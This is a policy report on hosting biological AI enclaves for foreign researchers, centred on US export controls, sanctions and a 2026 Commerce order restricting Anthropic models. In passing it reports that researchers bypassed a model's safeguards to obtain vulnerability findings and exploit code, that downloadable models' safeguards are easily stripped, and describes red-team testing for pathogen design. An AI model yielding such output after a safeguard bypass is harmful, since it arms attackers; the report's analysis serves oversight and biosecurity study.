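# Choosing a host country for biological AI enclaves that serve foreign researchers

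## What a biological AI enclave is, and how a country's law comes to apply to it

A biological AI enclave is a secure computing environment where approved scientists use hazardous biological models or data under supervision and can take out only results that someone has checked. The model might predict which mutations help a virus escape a vaccine, and the data might be laboratory measurements of how well mutant viruses infect cells. Both would be useful to vaccine designers, but also to someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. An enclave lets the vaccine designers use them without giving anyone a copy.

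Medical researchers have worked this way for years in trusted research environments. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States, where scientists run their code on patient records without removing the records. Many of the people who need an enclave for hazardous biology are foreigners, a difficulty that national health databases mostly don't have. The host country is the country where the enclave's servers are located. The operator is the legal person that runs the enclave, admits users and keeps files on them. The law of the host country, and of any other country with jurisdiction over the enclave, determines who may log in, who can shut the enclave down and who can read those files.

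For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who build and fund such tools. Some expected that foreign scientists would find it hard to join a platform run by a US national laboratory. One interviewee thought some researchers would hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

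The question of a host country hardly arises when a developer (the company or laboratory that built the model) vets its own users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes, as The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and each is its own operator. The question does arise when somebody proposes a shared enclave. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit that published Carter and Butchello's framework, plans something close to this. It intends to build a demonstration platform for managed access with partners.

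### A hypothetical enclave and its 100 applicants

Suppose a US company has built a model that predicts how mutations affect viral proteins, for example how tightly a surface protein binds to a human cell or whether antibodies still recognise it. The company decides to place the model in an enclave rather than publish it, and 100 scientists apply to use it.

| Applicants | Number |
|---|---|
| US nationals | 40 |
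| Nationals of other Australia Group countries | 35 |
| Brazilians and Kenyans | 15 |
| Chinese nationals | 8 |
| Iranians (one in Lausanne, one in Tehran) | 2 |

The Australia Group is an informal group of mostly Western states that keep common export control lists for chemical and biological items. An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. Membership is therefore a rough guide to which countries the US government trusts with these items. We assume that all 100 are real scientists with real projects, so if one of them is kept out, the cause is the law and not a failure of vetting.

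### One session

One of the Kenyans is a virologist in Nairobi working on a vaccine against Rift Valley fever. She wants to know which mutations in the virus's surface protein would let it evade the antibodies her vaccine produces.

She applies through her institute, as Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist*, which borrows from the rules that make banks identify their customers. The institute confirms her identity and job, vouches for the project, and loses standing with the operator if she turns out to be a fraud. The operator keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts. That suits a large university better than a young company, and a later version of *Know Your Scientist* suggests that start-ups find an established institution to sponsor them. It may not suit an institute in Nairobi very well either. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend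 to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to weigh the evidence.

The operator then does its own checks. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello suggest holding a video call or checking a government identity document, searching for publications or conference talks, reviewing grant papers, and talking to someone else at the institute who knows the project. Feldman and colleagues would also have the operator refuse anyone on three US government lists: the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List. An operator in Geneva that adopts these lists lets the US government decide some of its admissions, even before any question of jurisdiction arises.

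Once admitted, she logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. She then works on an isolated virtual machine that accepts no connections from the internet and lets her install only approved software. She uploads her protein sequence and a list of mutations, and the model runs on the enclave's processors and scores each mutation.

The enclave checks the scores before releasing them to her. In a trusted research environment, staff, a program or both check every result before release, and the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* extends the rule to the outputs of AI models. Dundee's staff check whether anyone could identify a patient from the result, which is a fairly tractable question. Biological results are harder to check. Software can compare a sequence with known pathogens, but Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such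 comparison misses new designs and that nobody can yet predict reliably whether a sequence is dangerous. In this case the answer the virologist wants (which mutations defeat the antibodies) is itself the hazardous part, so the checker has to rely on her declared purpose. In a parallel example from Feldman and colleagues, a user designing influenza vaccines has a reason to produce sequences that look like viral proteins, unlike a user who claims to study mitochondria.

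UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, is adding a check on results leaving its research platform after a data leak. According to its *Oversight Committee Report June 2026* (2026), people connected with three approved projects exported records of individual participants, which then appeared in a listing on the online marketplace Xianyu. In one case, by the lead researcher's account, a temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login. UK Biobank closed the platform in April. Its notice *UKB-RAP* set out a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, then a manual check of limited capacity, then an automated check by early 2027. The leaked data were health records, but shared logins and unchecked downloads would be the same weak points for pathogen data.

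Finally, Bloomfield and colleagues want a tamper-proof log of who used what, when and how, so that investigators can trace any misuse.

The virologist leaves with a table of scores. She does not get the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because with them she could run the model at home unsupervised. The enclave keeps her passport details, the letters from her institute, her queries (which reveal her unpublished hypotheses), the results and the log. Researchers can't use the enclave without leaving these user records behind. More thorough vetting adds more information to the records, so a government that gets hold of them can learn more.

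### Why the model stays inside

The case for keeping model weights inside the enclave is that nobody can recall them once they have left. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes tests on downloadable models in which her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards. Carter and Butchello write that anyone who holds a biological tool's code, data and weights can likewise remove its guardrails, retrain it and pass it on.

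Their answer is managed access, which means giving a tool only to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked, with stricter checks for riskier tools. They sort tools into four risk levels, and they ask less of a user who only sends queries to a hosted model than of one who receives the whole model:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may query a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
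| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Their example of a level 4 tool is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do. The hypothetical company's model is close to that. On a strict reading of the table, the virologist would need only a good reason, since she never receives the model itself. An operator would probably want the project papers anyway, because checking the results depends heavily on knowing the project.

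Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Most data would fall in BDL-0 and remain unrestricted. BDL-4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural strains. BDL-3 covers data on the same sort of traits in unenhanced viruses that are likely to infect humans. For these top two levels, they call for a trusted research environment, and they would bar the export of raw weights from models trained there on high-hazard content.

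They have some evidence that data matter this much. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly. When some of the same researchers trained it further on human-infecting viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. It is less certain that the upper levels are in the right place. The scheme is based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are the scarce input, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models improve enough, they will have to redraw the levels. Neither scheme has legal force, but the hypothetical model belongs near the top of both, and an enclave is a reasonable place for it.

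### Five ways a state gets a hold on an enclave

**Server location** is the obvious basis for a country's law to apply. The host country can send in police, seize the machines or order the operator to shut them down, all without another government's help.

**The operator's incorporation and ownership** can bring an enclave under another country's law, because a court with power over a company can order it to act anywhere. If the operator's staff in one country can open files stored in another, a judge where the staff work may be able to make them do it. If a parent company controls the operator, the parent's home courts can order the parent to use that control.

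An enclave's operator can be in a different country from the building that houses its machines. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a service for medical data at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, in which the centre would supply isolated machines and storage, while the institution that owns the data would run everything on them and alone hold the encryption keys. Police who seized the disks could not read the files without the institution's keys, and the institution might be in another country, under the jurisdiction of that country's courts.

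**The origin of the model and other technology** matters because some export control laws continue to apply to an item after it leaves the country. Under US law, for example, passing American software or technical knowledge from a second country to a third may need US government permission. A given biological model may or may not be on a control list. But Carter and Butchello note that export controls can apply to databases that are shared across borders without being public, and an international vaccine funder they interviewed expected that some of its databases or models might come under such rules. A developer can also write conditions into the licence and withdraw the model if the operator breaks them.

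**The nationality or residence of users and staff** brings in the laws of other countries. US export law can treat showing controlled knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Sanctions, which are bans on dealing with named persons or whole countries, often depend on where someone lives, so an Iranian in Lausanne and an Iranian in Tehran may be treated differently. People tend to forget that these laws also apply to staff. An American who vets applicants for a Swiss operator in Geneva is still bound by US sanctions.

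**The source of the data** is the last way a country's law can come to apply. A government, hospital or database may release data on condition that they stay in the country or go only to certain recipients, and the condition still applies wherever the data go. CEPI, a vaccine funder developing an AI platform for users around the world, already faces this problem. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, explain that the platform's tiers of access must protect human genomes, clinical data and data under international sharing agreements, as well as guard against biological misuse. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of their training data. If a data provider or a court took that literally, conditions on the data would apply to the model's weights too.

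Now suppose the US company runs the enclave itself from a building in Virginia, and moves the servers to Geneva to reassure its foreign users.

| Link | Servers in Virginia | Servers in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Server location | United States | Switzerland |
| Operator | US company | US company |
| Origin of the model | United States | United States |
| Users and staff | The 100 applicants, US staff | The 100 applicants, US staff |
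| Source of the data | Unchanged | Unchanged |

After the enclave moves to Geneva, US agents can no longer walk in and take the machines. But an American court can still order the company to produce the virologist's file, US export law can still apply to the model, and the applicant is still in Tehran. Switzerland also gains power over the enclave, so more governments have power over it than before. Sending the weights to Geneva is itself an export from the United States.

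To loosen the other links the company would have to do other things. It could hand the enclave to an independent Swiss body with its own board and staff. (A [Geneva foundation already manages access](#) to some hazardous data, though not to a model like this one.)

Nothing it does will change where the model came from, and it can change the nationalities of its users only by turning people away.

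### The order in which to test a host

That asymmetry suggests starting with export controls, because they can exclude whole groups of applicants at once and because, for an American model, many of the same controls apply in every host country. If the US government forbids foreigners to use the model, 60 of the 100 applicants are excluded, and there is little point in comparing Swiss and Canadian privacy laws.

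Sanctions affect fewer applicants, perhaps only the two Iranians and anyone whose employer is on a sanctions list. But they can also deter the banks and cloud suppliers that the operator needs to stay open.

Compelled disclosure is a legal order that forces an operator or its supplier to hand over records. It affects who can read users' files, not who can log in, so it makes sense to consider it once it is clear who the users are. The choice of host country and the design of the operator start to make a real difference at this stage.

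Data localization rules, which keep data in a country or restrict who abroad may receive it, can come fourth, because a scientist who cannot bring her own measurements to the enclave may still find the model useful with public sequences.

Comparing countries and the special protections they offer, such as immunity from the host's own courts and police, is worthwhile only after these tests. The result of one test can also affect another. For example, an operator that reincorporates abroad to keep its records away from American judges becomes a foreign recipient of an American model and has to return to the export question.

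## Checking whether US export controls let a foreign researcher in

Suppose for now that the enclave is in Virginia and the US company operates it. The company may need the US government's permission to send the Kenyan virologist her table of scores, depending on what is in the table, whether the information is or soon will be public, and her citizenship.

Two sets of regulations could apply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and are much stricter. Under either, the company would probably be responsible, not the virologist. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues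 that the exporter of a model's output is the company that deployed the model and gave the user access, because it can decide what goes out. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

### What leaves the enclave

Export law may well apply to model weights. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that AI models, and the algorithms and training data behind them, may fall under export controls as "software" or "technology". But the virologist never receives the weights, and she doesn't receive the program's source code either. Even for foreigners inside the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* counts the release of source code as an export but not the release of object code, the compiled form in which a program runs. (Whether using the model from Nairobi is an export in itself is a separate question.)

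That leaves the results and any advice from staff, and either can be an export even if nobody sends a file. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a release happens when a foreigner inspects something that reveals controlled technology, or when somebody discusses it with her, orally or in writing. Blocking downloads therefore does not help if the scores appear on her screen. If a staff scientist explains to her on a call why a cluster of mutations defeats an antibody, the explanation may need a licence too, although it never passes through the enclave's check on results.

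The operator may need an export licence for foreign staff who check results, as well as for the user. For example, a Brazilian biochemist who checks results in Virginia sees every table before the user does.

### Whether the results are controlled

In the EAR, "technology" means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. The operator therefore has to look first at the listed items and then at the information about them. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, which sets out when an exporter needs a licence, together give this picture:

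| Entry | What it covers | Where a licence is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1C351 | Viruses, bacteria, toxins and fungi that infect or poison people and animals | Everywhere outside the Australia Group; for ricin and saxitoxin, everywhere |
| 1C353 | Genes of the listed organisms and toxins, and modified organisms that contain them | The same |
| 1C354 | Plant pathogens | Everywhere outside the Australia Group |
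| 1E001, 1E351 | Technology for the items above | The same as for the item concerned |

The list includes Rift Valley fever virus, Ebola, Nipah, Lassa and about fifty others, but not measles or dengue. If a scientist asked the model the virologist's question about measles instead, these entries would not apply, so the operator has to classify each project rather than classify the model once.

The entry on genes is broader for viruses than for bacteria. It controls a bacterial gene only if the gene is a significant hazard or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity", which includes helping an organism evade immunity or resist medicines, but it controls any gene specific to a listed virus. DNA that codes for a mutated Rift Valley fever surface protein is therefore controlled whatever the mutations do.

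The virologist gets scores, though, not DNA. The regulations don't settle whether a table of which mutations escape an antibody is "necessary" to develop or produce the virus. It arguably is, because anyone designing a vaccine-resistant strain would want this table, and design is usually part of development. The counterargument is that nobody could grow or assemble a virus with the table alone. The heading of entry 1E001, as reproduced in *Classification Details*, covers information for "development" or "production", whereas the licensing section in Part 742 refers, for pathogens, to technology for their production or disposal. A company lawyer arguing that the table isn't controlled would start with that difference. But a wrong guess can bring civil and criminal penalties, so a cautious operator would assume that the table is controlled.

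As Just Security points out, the export control definitions depend on content, so it makes no difference that a machine produced the table. The Law Reform Institute, a US policy organisation, had an ITAR expert assess answers from public models of four leading US developers. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled. The testers used plain questions and didn't try to defeat safeguards. They also didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test is better evidence that the answers are legally controlled than that they are dangerous.

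The arms regulations would be a bigger problem for the enclave. They cover "technical data" on biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and the pathogen entries refer exporters to Category XIV of the US Munitions List for "modified biological agents". Three lawyers, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that even an informal talk with a foreigner about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need authorisation. A vaccine project on a natural virus seems to fall under the EAR instead. But the company's model finds changes that let a virus evade immunity, which brings it closer to what the arms regulations cover than most biological software, and the company would do well to ask the State Department before it opens the enclave to anyone.

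### Published information and fundamental research

Neither set of regulations covers information that is already public. Under the EAR, information is public if anyone can get it, for instance from an open website, and pass it on without restriction. The ITAR definition ("public domain") is narrower and requires the information to be available through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research that scientists ordinarily publish.

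The table would qualify as published information if it only repeated measurements that other laboratories had published, but the virologist came to the enclave because nobody has measured her mutations. A model can combine public facts, or extrapolate from them, to produce information that no source contains. Just Security adds that an answer to one user's prompt isn't a publication, even when the model is open to the public. That point is even harder to dispute in an enclave that admits only vetted users.

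The fundamental research exemption looks more promising. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts what comes out of research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. Academic vaccine work is a clear example. But the exemption doesn't cover controlled technology that somebody releases to a scientist so that she can do the research. The table is arguably both a result of her project and knowledge from a proprietary model that the company supplies as an input. It is unclear which description would prevail.

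The enclave's own safety check may also bring its results under export control. Research counts as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. The regulation allows reviews to protect patents or to avoid accidentally disclosing a sponsor's secrets, internal reviews by federal agencies and federally funded research centres, and US government reviews that the researchers accept voluntarily. It doesn't list biosecurity reviews by a private operator. If the operator withholds part of the table, or lets the virologist use the scores on condition that she doesn't publish them, the exemption probably no longer applies.

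Results regain the exemption once all restrictions on publishing them are lifted, so the operator could check the table and then release it unconditionally. That might work for a harmless result, but the enclave was built to prevent the unconditional release of results such as a list of mutations that defeat a vaccine.

Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that a project also loses the exemption if they accept citizenship-based limits on who may join the research team. By that reading, an operator that excludes Chinese scientists as a precaution could weaken the claim to the exemption for everyone else.

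### Whose nationality counts

If the virologist stays in Nairobi, sending her the table is an ordinary export to Kenya. If she flies to Virginia and reads it there, the release counts under the deemed export rule as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. That is still Kenya, so the trip doesn't change the export's destination.

The words "most recent" can change which country a release counts as going to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, give the example of an Indian who obtains permanent residence in Britain. BIS treats a release to him as a release to Britain, whether he is in Britain, Germany or the United States. In the same way, a release to a Kenyan with British permanent residence would count as a release to an Australia Group country. The rule does not apply to foreigners with a US green card,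 or to refugees and people with asylum in the United States. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

Under this rule, the Iranian in Lausanne counts as Swiss if she has permanent residence in Switzerland, an Australia Group country, and as Iranian if she is on a temporary student permit. The arms regulations (ITAR) are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under the ITAR counts as an export to every country in which the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, so an Iranian who became Swiss twenty years ago still counts as Iranian under the ITAR.

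An applicant's employer can matter as well. If a scientist is on sabbatical from an institution on the Commerce Department's Entity List, BIS treats technology released to the scientist as released to the institution. The operator then needs a licence, even if the technology could otherwise go to the scientist's home country without one. This doesn't apply to former employees, so the operator should ask applicants whether they still hold a post at home.

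### Ways to get permission

Until December 2023, the operator would have needed a licence to send this kind of knowledge even to Britain or Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed that requirement for members of the Australia Group, which had 43 members including the United States. The bureau reasoned that members have comparable controls. It had approved about 1,000 applications of this kind in 2021 and denied none. The requirement remained for ricin and saxitoxin because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so an enclave with a model of toxins would still have to apply for licences for its British users.

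For everyone else, the operator can look for a licence exception. The most likely one is License Exception GOV, which covers foreign ministries, agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The technology has to be for official use. The virologist might qualify if she worked for a Kenyan government laboratory in a joint programme with the United States, but probably not if she worked at an independent institute.

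Failing that, the operator applies for a licence, which Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel say can take a month or more. BIS decides case by case whether the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. Among other things it considers:

- whether the stated use is appropriate
- the importing country's record on non-proliferation and the quality of its export controls
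- the risk that somebody diverts the item
- whether the recipient can store it securely
- what assurances the recipient gives

An enclave helps with several of these, because the operator already has a file on the virologist's project and the virologist never holds the model. But she will have the table and could email it to anyone, and an enclave in Virginia doesn't improve Kenya's export controls.

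BIS can also grant a multi-year licence for repeated releases to named people, which suits an enclave well because its operator knows every user by name. If an application must include a Technology Control Plan, BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A well-run enclave would already have most of these.

The ITAR is far stricter, because the State Department has to authorise almost every release to a foreigner. Canada, Britain and Australia have some exemptions, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. The department can also grant multi-year authorisations, again for named recipients and for technical data the applicant has specified. Specifying in advance what a model will produce isn't easy, so a company in doubt may prefer to keep foreigners out.

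### What Americans may not support

The EAR also restrict what US persons do, wherever they are. Without authorisation, an American on the enclave's help desk, for example, may not provide any service that she knows "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons.

A parallel rule covers exports for biological weapons programmes in any country, and it can apply to items that are on no control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell an exporter directly that a specific export needs a licence. A table of measles scores may therefore need a licence even if it is unlisted. If the user's queries stop matching the project in her file, an American employee who keeps helping her takes a personal legal risk.

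### The dispute over safety testing

Most of the published argument about these rules concerns people who test models. Before releasing a model, a developer has specialists try to get it to design pathogens or write laboratory protocols for them. Many of the best specialists are foreigners. The prompts, answers and reports may all contain controlled knowledge, and fixing whatever the testers find may mean sharing more of it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue that testing takes weeks, while a licence can take a month or more, and one round of tests might need several licences from two agencies. They say this leaves developers with poor options, which are to delay the product, test only with Americans, test less, or break the law. They conclude that the rules may be making biological weapons more likely, although they are meant to prevent them.

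They also worry about the rule on US persons. An American testing a model might get it to describe how to modify a pathogen, which could in theory count as assisting the design of a weapon. They think it plainly doesn't, but BIS hasn't confirmed this, and a researcher may not want to rely on their opinion when she faces prison if it is wrong.

OpenAI has made the same complaint. In a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, it called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations, so that AI companies could test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without a licence for each case. The submission shows that at least one large developer finds the rules a nuisance, though that developer is also asking for lighter regulation. In describing the problem, neither the submission nor the three lawyers' article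 identifies a particular test that the need for a licence delayed or prevented.

The Australia Group exemption weakens the argument somewhat. The article's examples involve Canadians, Britons and Europeans, and the EAR require no licence for most releases to them. The lawyers acknowledge this, and one of their examples, a Canadian asking a model how to make ricin, is among the few cases that still need one. So the serious obstacle for testers from allied countries is the ITAR. For testers from India or Brazil, the obstacle depends on whether the country belongs to the Australia Group (India does, Brazil doesn't).

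The lawyers also point out that if a public model gives a foreigner controlled biological knowledge, the developer may have made an illegal export. That gives the developer a reason to test the model for such knowledge before releasing it. A blanket exemption for AI companies would remove that reason, so the lawyers propose narrower changes: guidance that honest testing doesn't breach the rule on US persons, faster licence decisions, and an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and submit to audits.

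A biological AI enclave would already meet most of those conditions, since it vets people and logs what they do. But the proposed exception covers testing but not ordinary vaccine research, and it might be limited to people from low-risk countries. The Kenyan virologist could easily fail both requirements. She is also less pressed for time than a tester before a product launch, since a month's wait is tolerable in a vaccine project that lasts years, though not during an outbreak.

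The agencies don't seem to have adopted these proposals. Just Security reported that neither had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. In January 2026, Part 742's licensing section for biological items had no special rule for AI or safety testing, and the text on fundamental research still dates from 2016. Meanwhile, the US government has restricted access to some models outright. Jones Walker, a law firm, sees the 2026 episode involving Anthropic as a sign that a model's capability can itself become subject to national security controls.

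### The 100 applicants

To count the applicants, we assume that everyone works on a listed virus, that the results are controlled technology under the EAR, and that neither exclusion applies. We also assume that no foreign applicant has a green card or a second nationality, that nobody works for an institution on the Entity List, and that the Iranian in Lausanne has only a temporary permit.

The 40 Americans and the 35 nationals of other Australia Group countries, 75 people in all, need no licence. The 15 Brazilians and Kenyans need one, and their chances of getting it seem reasonable if they have a proper project and a respectable institute.

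The remaining ten are unlikely to get in. For the eight Chinese nationals, BIS applies its ordinary test for biological items and then a second test from the national security section of the regulations. Part 742 generally prescribes refusal for Russia and Belarus but not for China, so "unlikely" is a judgement about how officials would view a Chinese application for vaccine-escape data. The two Iranians face a comprehensive embargo. If the one in Lausanne had permanent residence, she would move to the first group for export purposes, but sanctions would still be a problem.

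The count changes a great deal if the results fall into a different legal class:

| How the results count | No licence needed | Licence needed | Of these, unlikely to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR technology for a listed virus | 75 | 25 | 10 |
| EAR technology for ricin or saxitoxin | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| ITAR technical data | 40 | 60 | At least 10 |
| Under the EAR but on no list | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| Published information or fundamental research | 100 | 0 | 0 |

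The last two rows differ because the embargo on Iran covers more than the listed items, while the EAR does not cover published information or fundamental research.

The virologist's access depends more on how her table is classified than on her own record. If the table is unlisted, she can start as soon as the operator has vetted her. If it is controlled technology, she has to wait for a licence, and if it is technical data, the company may decide that a licence isn't worth applying for. The company should ask the government to classify the results before admitting anyone, because 23 of its 100 applicants (the Brazilians, Kenyans and Chinese) need a licence under the first reading but not under the fourth.

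## When the home government bars all foreigners at once: the US order of June 2026

The count above assumes that the US government follows its published lists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from them by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners from any country could use its two newest models.

The case is good evidence of the power that the US government claims over an American model, and of how quickly it can use that power. It is much weaker evidence of how officials would treat an enclave of vetted biologists, because their concern here was cyberattacks and both models were general-purpose.

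### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

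The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, effective immediately, to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

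Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for what he called "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned on 1 July.

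By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used the Commerce Department's power to tell an exporter directly, in an "is informed" letter, that an item needs a licence. The department doesn't publish these letters or consult anyone outside government before sending them. It has sent them fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but those letters concerned particular customers.

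Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) goes through its clauses. Anthropic needed a licence to do any of the following with either model:

- send or take it out of the United States
- send it from one foreign country to another
- transfer it within a foreign country
- release it to a foreign person inside the United States

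The company could apply for licences through the usual online portal. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed the order, which would last until BIS replaced it.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the EAR. The second, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

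The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order applied worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

For the hypothetical enclave, the order's breadth matters more than its exact grounds. Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is anyone without US citizenship or a green card, plus any organisation not incorporated in the United States. An order with the same wording would therefore remove the advantage of the 35 applicants from other Australia Group countries, who would need a licence just as the Kenyan and Chinese applicants do.

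The department might find it easier to justify such a letter for a biological model. Just Security notes that the statute allows "is informed" letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. A model that predicts vaccine escape is more closely connected to such weapons than a general-purpose chatbot is to military intelligence.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

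An export licence requirement applies only if something is exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, since whoever has them has the technology. But users never get the weights, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that some of these employees may be needed to fix the problem.

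A model's outputs can be exports too, as the virologist's table may be. But Lutnick put the requirement on the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that his letter didn't mention outputs, or any controlled item that outputs would help someone make.

The letter treated giving a foreigner access to the model as "releasing" it to her, which contradicts what BIS had told companies for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software in the cloud isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. A 2016 BIS rule also supports this view, because it requires a release to reveal the technology and doesn't count potential access. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer learns nothing about its weights or architecture.

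The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The department could argue that if enough access amounts to a copy, then access is a release. Harvard Law Review responds that object code is exempt even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

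The strength of the distillation argument against an enclave depends on the model. An operator that logs every query and checks every result should notice an attempt to copy a large model. A narrow model is easier to copy in part. A viral protein of 500 amino acids has 9,500 possible single changes (19 alternatives at each position), and a user who obtained all their scores would have most of what the model can predict about single changes to that protein. Limiting queries per project would help prevent this, but would also hinder some honest work.

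The case against the department looks stronger on the text of the regulations. Anthropic could also argue that the EAR exempt widely disseminated software and that Fable 5 was on sale to the public, an argument an enclave would lack. But no court had ruled on any of this when the letter arrived, and Anthropic complied within hours while saying publicly that it disagreed. A small operator facing criminal penalties would surely comply too.

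If access counts as a release, the virologist would need a licence to log in, however her results are classified. That would be true whether she asked about Rift Valley fever or measles, and even if every score she received were already published in a journal.

### The government's case

Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused.

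Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. It reports that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it named the models, and other people can test most of them.

Officials also worried about who the users were. Semafor reported that the US government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. For an enclave operator, this suggests that doubts about one user institution can contribute to an order against all foreigners.

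In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order in testimony to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval and that this one had not gone through interagency review. A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm with the White House, but Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such work.

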